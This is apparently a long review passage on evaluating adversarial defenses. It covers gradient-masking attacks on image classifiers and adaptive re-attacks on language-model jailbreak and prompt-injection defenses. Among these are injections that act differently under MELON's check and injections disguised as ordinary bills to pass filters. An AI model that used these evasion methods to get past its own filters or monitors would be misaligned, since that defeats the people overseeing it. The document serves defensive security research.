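In the example, this gives a gradient of 10 instead of 0, so the attacker knows to increase x. With steps of 0.02, the first step raises x to 0.64 and leaves the score at −0.5. The second raises it to 0.66 and changes the answer. Because the gradient is only approximate, such attacks often need more steps than usual. Attacks that also used the stand-in for the forward pass worked far worse against some defenses, because they no longer targeted the real system.

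Stochastic gradients come from defenses that behave randomly, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. Against these, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, as described earlier. The method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation and t₁, …, tₙ are samples of it,

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

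Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop, g, on each input. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps, and the product of so many factors can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. An attacker can use a stand-in for g, or search only among images that g would leave unchanged. To do the latter, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is smooth and g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z.

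### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the accepted defenses that claimed to resist attackers with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table gives robust accuracy in percent where the developers' figure and the new one are easiest to compare.

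| Defense | Main obstacle for the attacker | Developers' figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each color value as a row of ones and zeros ("thermometer") | Shattered gradients | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | Shattered gradients | 80 | 30 |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches or from a random part of its pixels | Shattered and stochastic gradients | over 60 | 0 |
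| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic gradients | 32.8 | 0 |
| Moving the image toward a more probable one with a generative model (PixelDefend) | Vanishing gradients | 46 | 9 |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient made it practical. The resulting images still worked when Athalye and colleagues required the classifier to be wrong on all ten random draws. The developers of another random defense, which switches off parts of the network, had only tested attacks that take a single step. Averaging over ten draws and correcting an unstable calculation reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%.

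One of the seven methods was a statistical test for adversarial images, which its developers had not proposed as a defense. It missed images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know about the test, so stored images of this kind were enough to reveal its weakness.

Defense-GAN, the partially broken defense, replaces each input with a similar image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defense would pass these on unchanged and have 0% accuracy. The real version searches imprecisely for a similar image, and its errors spoiled the attack. A second attack, which used a stand-in gradient, succeeded on 45% of images. Some of the remaining 55% accuracy therefore probably comes from the defense working less well than its designers intended.

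### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defense is blocking the search for adversarial examples rather than removing them. Most of these signs rest on the argument that an attacker with more information or freedom can't be worse off than one with less. If the results show otherwise, the attack is probably at fault.

- A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps. The longer attack could take the same step and then continue, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
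- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker does and has the gradients too. If ignoring the gradients helps, they are misleading. In the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding, replayed images from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
- An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so no classifier should keep any accuracy. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) used this test on image classifiers for voting and found that one attack without a limit left an accuracy of 16%. It took this as evidence of gradient masking.
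- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. In the rounding example, one in five points within the permitted range changes the answer, yet the plain gradient search finds none of them.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate. Every image within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, and the extra room should make new attacks possible. If the rate stays flat, the search isn't using that room.

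Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defense can pass these checks and still mask its gradients. Masking can also occur without an obvious cause such as rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found very strong masking in fully differentiable models.

### When developers attack their own defenses

Most developers eventually accepted that they had to test their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defense. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the proportion of defenses tested this way rose from nearly none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. Their study of thirteen defenses therefore tested whether the developers' adaptive attacks were good enough. They broke all thirteen with existing techniques. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for seven of them. The perturbation limit was 0.031,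 except for the ensemble trained to disagree, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | Developers' attack | New attack | Problem with the developers' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that keeps only its largest activations, with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 | Followed gradients that are valid only over tiny distances |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 | Unstable arithmetic corrupted the gradients |
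| Ensemble trained to disagree | 48.4 | 0 | Stopped too early |
| New training loss | 24 | under 0.5 | Optimized a loss that didn't suit the model |
| Mixing each input with other images | about 57 | 43.9 | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels (ME-Net) | 35 | 15 | Didn't average over the random deletions |
| Classifier with a detector for each class | 30 | 11 | Spent effort on fooling detectors that didn't matter |

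The measured accuracy of the ensemble trained to disagree depended heavily on the search settings. The developers had used only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps brought it to 20%, and 250 steps brought it to 10%. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, a different type of search to 5%, and repeats of that search to 0%. This took a more thorough search but no new insight into the defense.

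Other defenses took more thought to break. One detector was based on the assumption that random noise would change the classifier's scores more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images either unusually close to the boundary between two classes or classified with unusually high confidence, so they searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the random noise during the search, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary images, because the detector had relied on features specific to the standard attacks.

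The defense that mixes inputs with other images gives the clearest separation of retained gain from artifact. The base model had an accuracy of 42.5% without the defense. With the defense, accuracy was 63.4% under attacks that ignored it, an apparent gain of 20.9 percentage points. The developers' adaptive attack lowered accuracy to about 57%, which suggested a retained gain of 14.5 points. An attack that took gradients through the mixing step lowered it to 43.9%, so only 1.4 points of the gain were retained and the other 19.5 were an artifact.

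This case led Tramèr and colleagues to the rule of thumb that an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defense. If it does worse, the developers have certainly built a poor attack, since an attacker can always use the non-adaptive attack instead. This happened with ME-Net, where both attacks that the developers designed for it did worse than a standard method. Roughly equal results are weaker evidence of a poor attack, because an effective defense could leave nothing more for an adaptive attack to exploit. So far, though, a poorly adapted attack has been the more common explanation.

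The thirteen cases also show that a careful study can be wrong by a modest amount. Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers of the per-class detectors seemed to have done everything right, except that their attack had a slightly unsuitable goal. It tried to raise the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest, even if the classifier had chosen a different class. The corrected attack left one version of the defense with 11% accuracy and another with 37%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered these figures by only about one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought further attempts were unlikely to lower them much more.

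They warned against relying on any fixed set of attacks, as Debenedetti and colleagues later did. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of automated attacks, had already been used on four of the thirteen defenses. It had only partly broken two that the researchers went on to break completely. They concluded from this that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning by hand.

That claim now looks too strong. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether AI agents can break published image defenses when given each defense's paper and code. One early agent broke 75% of a set of simplified exercises but only 13% of the real research defenses. Another, with a stronger model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. Models have improved a lot since then, so these rates are probably far too low for current agents. The results still showed that an agent could sometimes break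 a real defense without human help, but an agent's failure was poor evidence that a defense worked.

### Defenses that compute more for each image

Some defenses use extra computation on every input, which makes them the nearest counterpart among image classifiers to a language model that deliberates before answering. They either try to clean the image before classifying it or adapt the network to it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine such defenses. With them, classifying an image took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying model alone. Four made that model easier to attack, and the other five made it slightly more robust but required much more computation.

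Several developers had tested their defenses by replaying attacks fitted to the underlying model, so the decomposition applies directly. The table's first three columns show robust accuracy in percent, and the last three are in percentage points.

| Defense | Underlying model | Replayed attack | Adapted attack | Apparent gain | Retained gain | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the network's activations | 0.0 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 28.9 |
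| Attacking the image again to undo the attack | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 2.9 | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Restoring the image's natural structure | 59.4 | 63.9 | 58.4 | 4.5 | −1.0 | 5.5 |
| Cleaning with a detector, CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 | 6.7 | −5.5 | 12.2 |
| Cleaning with a detector, street numbers | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 | 51.5 | 18.6 | 32.9 |

A negative retained gain means attackers did better with the defense in place. The differences of one or two points are too small to show real harm, but they rule out much benefit. The 18.6 points in the last row are not much of a success because the underlying model was so weak. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training gives over 40% on the same data, with no extra computation when the model is in use.

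One defense brings no real gain because of its design. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it has already chosen. This almost never changes the answer, so it can't correct a mistake, but it flattens the scores that attackers use for guidance. The developers reported an accuracy of 79.2%. Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the final label, not the scores, and measured 66.6% with or without the defense.

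Croce and colleagues also found that replaying attacks from standard software can make a defense look stronger than it is. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image by default. Developers who ran it on an already robust model and replayed the output were therefore mostly testing their defense on unaltered images. For one defense, this gave an accuracy of 60.9%, an apparent improvement on the underlying model's 53.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead replayed the attack's strongest attempts, including those that had failed on the underlying model, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

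### Estimates that settled well above zero

The most promising defenses of this kind use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The defense adds random noise to the input to try to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. Removing the noise takes many steps, and a computer may not have enough memory to calculate the full gradient through all of them, so the first evaluations used approximations.

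*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared several approximations on CIFAR-10. The developers of DiffPure, a leading version, had used a numerical method that saves memory but can give inaccurate gradients. With that method, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4%. Lee and Kim removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so they could calculate the gradient directly, and accuracy fell to 46.8%. The accuracy of a similar defense, GDMP, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%.

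BPDA, one of the successful attack techniques of 2018, was the least effective attack against DiffPure, leaving its accuracy at 81.5%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains this convincingly. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so the identity function approximates them well. A diffusion model substantially changes even clean images, so the same approximation points the attacker in the wrong direction. Developers who tested only with BPDA were using an attack suited to older defenses.

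Later studies mostly agree with the lower estimate for DiffPure. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.6% to 46.9%. *ADBM* (2024) criticized both earlier approximations as insufficient, but its own figures were between 42% and 49%, depending on how much noise the defense added. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate of 45.8%. Undefended classifiers usually have an accuracy near zero in this test, so DiffPure seems to keep a large gain under stronger attacks, even though a large part of the gain first reported was an artifact.

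The robustness of such a defense also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The same image may fool the system on one random draw and not on the next, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that researchers still disagree about how to handle this. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one draw to succeed. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with only nine steps, few enough to compute the full gradient, and reported a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%.

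The measured accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion defenses against DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes that a denoiser tends not to remove. Both defenses had an accuracy of 0.0%. DiffBreak tries to keep the image looking similar to the original, but it doesn't follow the usual limit on how much each color value can change. The result therefore doesn't contradict the estimates of about 45%, but it suggests that they apply only to one narrow kind of change.

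### A break that was itself broken

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions of classifiers attached to many of the network's layers, while keeping any one layer from dominating. Attacks on the system changed images in ways people could interpret, such as adding cat-like shapes when the target was "cat". Attacks on earlier robust models had done the same, so this looked like evidence of real robustness.

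In November 2024 a group that included Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack exceeded its own limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. After 20 rounds the total change could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the image with noise. The group acknowledged the error.

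The corrected study, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), kept to the limit and added results from a second group that had attacked the defense independently. The table shows how accuracy, in percent, fell as the attack improved.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
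| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Search on a copy without CrossMax, then replay | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging over the random noise as well | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The biggest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average during the search for adversarial images. Images fitted to this simpler copy worked better against the real system than images fitted to the real system directly. They should have failed if CrossMax had made the model robust, so CrossMax was mainly hiding the gradient.

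Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that anyone can use before trusting a failed attack. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack on the modified network. The attack found only 60% of these examples, so its failure to find any in a model is no basis for claiming that the model has none.

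Fort still maintains that the defense has meaningful robustness. He measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a properly limited attack on a stronger version. This is compatible with the 13.8% that Zhang and colleagues found, because they attacked a different model, trained with the publicly released code. Both figures are less than half of the 47.9% estimated with AutoAttack.

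Fort also objects that some successful attacks may not be errors by the model. He showed a lecture audience two altered images with a short list of possible labels, and most people made the same mistake as the classifier, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If an attack changes what a picture shows, the model is right to change its answer. But we can't tell how often this happens from two images chosen for a lecture, and Zhang and colleagues found that people could interpret the changes in only some of their altered images.

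### What survived, and whether the scrutiny is too harsh

Adversarial training is the main approach without a proof that has held up. Instead of adding a component to a finished model, developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. For model weights θ, loss ℓ and a largest permitted change ε, they look for

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

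The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The search for δ starts again each time the weights change, so a model can't do well just by moving away from the conditions that an old attack was tuned for. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best-known version and could not refute its developers' claims. The ninth of the ICLR defenses they examined, a related method, also held up, though its developers had claimed much less for it. By 2022 the strongest of the robust models that Croce and colleagues used as a base had reached 63%.

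This is still far below the 95% that an ordinary classifier achieves on unaltered images, and it mostly applies to the kind of change used in training. The method also depends on training against a strong attack. When developers combined it with a defense that masks gradients, the training attacks barely worked, and the model was less robust than with adversarial training alone. Accuracy under attack was 47% for adversarial training alone, 30% when combined with thermometer encoding, and 0.16% when combined with the network that keeps only its largest activations.

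Apart from adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues list only methods with some form of proof, including randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.

One could object that this scrutiny discourages partial progress. Researchers call a defense "broken" whether its accuracy falls to 0% or to 37%, so a newcomer may conclude that only a finished solution is worth publishing. RobustBench, the standard ranking of robust image models, excludes randomized defenses and those that run an optimization during use, because they are hard to evaluate reliably. Croce and colleagues concede that such restrictions may hold back progress on robust models. Zhang and colleagues also point out that researchers tried adversarial training and wrongly dismissed it before others revisited it more carefully.

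The objection is right that the word "broken" hides important differences. That is a reason to publish the re-measured numbers, but not to accept weaker attacks, because without a strong attack nobody can tell which part of a defense represents progress. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, attacked ME-Net's network alone, without the step that deletes and reconstructs pixels in each new image. The network kept an accuracy of about 10%, while an ordinary one would have almost none. This supported the developers' idea that training on reconstructed images can make a network somewhat more robust. The gain is small, and the original figure of 35% exaggerated it, but it is real and later researchers can build on it.

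## Re-attacking the defenses of language models

A short program that follows the gradient finds adversarial images far better than a person could, but no program works as well for text. Nasr and colleagues point out that automated searches for jailbreaks are slow and need careful tuning, and that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. Many developers therefore tested their language model defenses with stored attacks, or ran GCG unchanged with little computing power.

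Two early studies did adapt their attacks. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) got past the safety training of models in the Llama, Claude and GPT families. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attacked eight defenses against prompt injection. The researchers had white-box access to two agents built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed their search for attack strings to suit each defense. Against a detector, they searched for a string that would both hijack the agent and make the detector rate the text harmless. Against a paraphraser, they searched for one that the paraphraser would rewrite into a working attack. Against a perplexity filter, they used a search that produces readable text.

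The adapted attacks succeeded on more than half of the 100 test cases against every defense. One detector flagged 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the optimized ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

These results show that the defenses were weak, but not how much protection each one kept. With no defense, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The adapted attacks on the defended Llama agent did much better than plain injections on the undefended one, probably because an optimized string is a stronger attack, not because the defenses made the agent weaker. To calculate a retained gain, a tester has to run the same optimization on the undefended agent too.

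### Twelve defenses and one loop

Nasr and colleagues did this for many of the defenses they tested. Their study covers twelve defenses and treats every adaptive attack as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes one or more candidate texts, scores how well each one works on the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates the method of proposing new ones. They used four types of attacker:

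- **Gradient search.** This was ordinary GCG, which they used on one defense only. They consider gradient methods still unreliable for text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model with no safety training writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on a case, training adjusts the model's weights to favor what worked. For each defense, the attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that introduced it.
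- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. A plain record of success or failure would have given the search no way to recognize progress. Each search could query the defended system up to 800 times.
- **People.** Over 500 participants entered an online competition.

The twelve defenses fall into four groups. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text to distinguish it from trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds text optimized to block jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

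Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table shows their results for seven defenses added to Gemini 2.5 Pro and for MetaSecAlign 70B, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. All figures are percentages except the retained gain, which is in percentage points. The stored attack is AgentDojo's fixed "important message". The success rate for the search is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

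| Defense | Stored attack | Evolutionary search | Retained gain | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 30 | 100 | n/a | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 1 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 5 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 6 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 10 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 10 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 11 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 29 | 39 |
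| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 35 | 100 | n/a | 57 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5 | 96 | 4 | 73 |

The remaining four defenses did no better. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of tasks against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It made StruQ output the attacker's phrase in every test. Data Sentinel reported that its detector missed almost no injections, but the attacker could make the defended model do a task other than the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy.

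Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, because automated attackers also learn to exploit the scoring. When attacking StruQ, one attacker could choose the phrase that the model had to output. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but didn't test the defense.

### What the jump from 1% to 99% contains

The study's best-known result is that attack success against Spotlighting rose from 1% to 99%. Both figures are for Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign 70B, a model that already resists injections. MetaSecAlign alone had rates of 5% and 96% (its developers had reported 2% on stored attacks), so the model itself accounts for most of the resistance behind the 1% figure. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly stopped even the stored attack.

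The two figures also differ in the number of attempts. The stored attack is a single text, while the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. On Gemini with no defense, switching from the stored attack to the search raised the success rate from 30% to 100%. Most of the jump in each row would therefore have happened without a defense, so the jump is a poor measure of how much the defense's protection had been overstated.

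The retained gains in the table avoid this problem because they compare the search with itself. Most are small, and a gap of five points is only four scenarios. Nasr and colleagues also note that the search's results vary a lot from run to run. PIGuard's gain of 29 points is too large to dismiss as run-to-run variation, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will block some attacks too. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest robustness if developers tuned the filters to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

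The stored attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so replaying it could not have shown a benefit from any defense. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model and 47% with Spotlighting, a retained gain of 28 points with no loss of usefulness. That conflicts with the study's general conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness and with its headline attack success rate of over 95% against Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible but untested. With only one search per scenario, it is hard to tell whether Spotlighting helps this model.

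### The same attacks for the same effort

If a defense checks something that matters, attackers should have to attack differently to get past it. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without the prompting defenses. One common type presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching does not counter this, because it only reminds the model of the user's task, and the attacker's step is presented as necessary for that task.

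Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also barely changed the number of queries the search needed. In the scenarios where it succeeded on Gemini, the median was 13 queries without a defense and 14 with either one. On MetaSecAlign, the median was 37 with or without them. By contrast, PIGuard raised the median on Gemini to 46, and MetaSecAlign's training raised it from 14 on the original Llama model to 37.

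These comparisons can reveal differences that a success rate misses, since two systems can both fail 99% of the time even if attacks on one are rarer or harder to find. Here neither the kind of attack nor the number of queries needed changed, which is strong evidence that the two prompting defenses had almost no effect on Gemini. The evidence on kinds of attack is weaker than the query counts because it is a general observation without a published tally.

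### A real check that depends on a secret

MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarize the material the agent has read. If the agent calls the same tool both times, the call probably didn't come from the user's request, so MELON flags the material as containing an injection. This is a sensible test of what caused the agent's action, and it doesn't depend on how the injection is worded.

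An injection can evade MELON by behaving differently in the two runs. Nasr and colleagues first ran their search on Llama 3.3 70B without telling the attacker how MELON worked. The attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios because some injections happened to trigger the harmful action only in the first run. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON, it soon wrote injections that asked for the harmful action during ordinary work and for innocent behavior during a summary, which raised the success rate to 95%.

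The same search succeeded in every scenario on the undefended model. MELON therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 24 points when the attacker didn't know about it, but by only 5 when the attacker did. The 19-point difference is protection that lasts only while the method stays secret. This protection differs from the gain a punctuation remark might produce, because MELON detects injections for the right reason until attackers learn to work around it. A company could benefit from such a defense for a while, but MELON has been published, so anyone who deploys it has to assume that attackers can read how it works.

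### People against automated search

The human competition had 40 challenges, based on AgentDojo scenarios, and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections, watched the agent respond, and tried again. They didn't know whether a defense was running, but they still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The contestants had an advantage, since up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

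A capable automated search with a budget of 800 queries found attacks in 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%). It found none in the other nine, although people found working attacks in all of them. A developer who relied on the search alone would have counted those nine as safe.

The competition also recorded the share of submissions that succeeded with and without each defense, but these rates are harder to use. With MELON, they fell on five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, they rose on five of six, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard almost certainly didn't help the attackers. Contestants earned more points for shorter injections, so those who found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting variations of it. Nasr and colleagues also warn that beginners and people who spammed the form may account for most submissions. The large falls with MELON are at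 least consistent with a real check that the contestants didn't know about.

### A cheaper attacker, and defenses that held

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, object that the attacks of Nasr and colleagues show which defenses an attacker with full knowledge and generous resources could break in principle. Their attacker knows only the general types of defense that exist. It sees how often an injection succeeds, but not the agent's reasoning or the defense. A language model reviews a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why some worked, and writes a new one, repeating this process for a total of six rounds. Each injection also has to work for many user requests, because a real attacker who plants text on a web page can't know what the user will ask.

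The table applies the decomposition to their results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 pairs of user and attacker tasks. With no defense, the stored attack succeeded in 58.6% of these pairs, and the agent completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks. The first two columns and the last are percentages, and the middle three are in percentage points.

| Defense | Stored attack | AutoDojo attack | Apparent gain | Retained gain | Artifact | Ordinary tasks completed |
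|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 58.6 | 30.6 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 46.0 | 25.2 | 20.8 | 64.9 |
| Protect AI | 7.2 | 15.4 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 8.2 | 47.4 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | 56.0 | 52.2 | 3.8 | 49.1 |
| Progent | 8.2 | 7.7 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 63.2 |
| ROPE | 6.4 | 4.4 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 0.0 | 26.3 |

The AutoDojo rate is sometimes lower than the stored one because Ma and colleagues required every reported injection to be new. A real attacker could use the stored attack, so the retained gain in the table is based on the higher of the two rates.

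The first three defenses in the table are filters. PIGuard stopped every stored attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones, so almost half of its apparent gain was an artifact. In one case, PIGuard deleted nearly all of the stored injection, which was a direct command to the assistant. The adapted version looked like an ordinary bill that named the attacker's account, and PIGuard passed it unchanged because the filter had been detecting text that sounds like an instruction.

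This worked best when the agent's task depended on the material it read. With PIGuard, the attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user asked the agent to carry out whatever tasks it found in a document or message, and in 17.3% of cases where the user named the action and all its details. Only four user tasks were of the first kind, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but open-ended instructions clearly make an agent easier to attack.

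Progent, ROPE and CaMeL restrict what the agent may do or where the details of an action may come from, so rewording the injection did not help the attacker. DRIFT also restricts actions, but it relies on a language model to judge some of them. The adapted attacks raised its attack success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%, and the rate also rose on the other four models tested. DRIFT still kept over 90% of its apparent gain, so it would be misleading to call it broken alongside PIGuard.

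Some of these defenses made the models complete fewer ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini completed 26.3% of them, and on a second, more open-ended benchmark, Progent cut the completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE lowered completion rates by only a few points on both benchmarks, but it is partly the work of the researchers who tested it, so a re-attack by someone else would be more convincing.

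The retained gains could also be overestimated because the attacker was weak. Doubling the iterations from six to twelve raised the success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving the attacker more information, including PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, lowered the rate to 23.4%. This result points to a flaw in the search, as it does when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Ma and colleagues think the attacking model focused on passing the filter and wrote injections that the agent no longer followed. Another attack did better than AutoDojo against DRIFT with the same number of queries.

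These rates are much lower than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reported for PIGuard, but the studies measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries succeeded, while Ma and colleagues reported how often one finished injection worked across many user requests. The studies also used different target models, which matters a great deal. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, the stored attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases and AutoDojo in 1.8%.

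### When the developers' own adaptive attack finds nothing

The developers of JBShield, a jailbreak detector that examines a model's internal states, reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, even against an attack adapted to it. JBShield calculates two scores for each prompt p. The first, s_t, measures how strongly the model's internal state resembles its state on harmful requests, and the second, s_j, how strongly it resembles the state that jailbreaks produce. It flags the prompt only if both are high enough:

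flag(p) = (s_t ≥ T_t) and (s_j ≥ T_j)

where T_t and T_j are fixed thresholds. Because of the "and", an attacker needs to lower only one score.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, developed a working attack on Llama-3-8B in stages, using 100 harmful requests. They first modified GCG to push the model's internal state away from refusal, without considering the detector. At most 6.1% of the resulting suffixes both evaded JBShield and produced harmful output. When they instead targeted the detector's two scores, lowering both with equal weight succeeded with 14.2% of suffixes, while lowering only the harmfulness score succeeded with 50.0%. Adding the push away from refusal to the latter attack raised its success rate to 53.4%. The rate was 30.7% when they switched on the JBShield component that steers the model back toward refusal.

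The last improvement is smaller than it looks because Derya and Sunar calculated these rates only over the prompts for which the search produced a suffix. The search produced one for 94 of the 100 prompts in the attack on the harmfulness score alone and for 88 in the final version. Both attacks succeeded on 47 of the 100 prompts, so the useful discovery was which score to lower.

It isn't clear why the original test found nothing. JBShield's developers had also tried to weaken the harmfulness score, but they didn't describe their search objective in detail or release code for it. The case resembles the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, where an attack with roughly the right goal could still fail because of the details. JBShield's scores do respond to something real about harmful prompts, so this case differs from a lucky mismatch with old suffixes. However, its decision rule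 gave attackers an easy way around those scores.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, RTV, which compares internal states at three layers and five token positions with those from ordinary harmless and harmful requests. It caught all 164 prompts they had made to fool JBShield, but these were stored attacks that had not been adapted to RTV. When they attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked, they succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as they had against JBShield.

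That is better evidence than a replay, but RTV is in roughly the same position as JBShield was before the re-attack, with a low attack success rate in a test run by its own developers. RTV also missed 42% of the jailbreaks generated by PAIR and 28% of those from AutoDAN, although neither method was designed to evade it. An attacker who started with fluent jailbreaks like these, instead of a suffix search, might succeed much more than 7% of the time.

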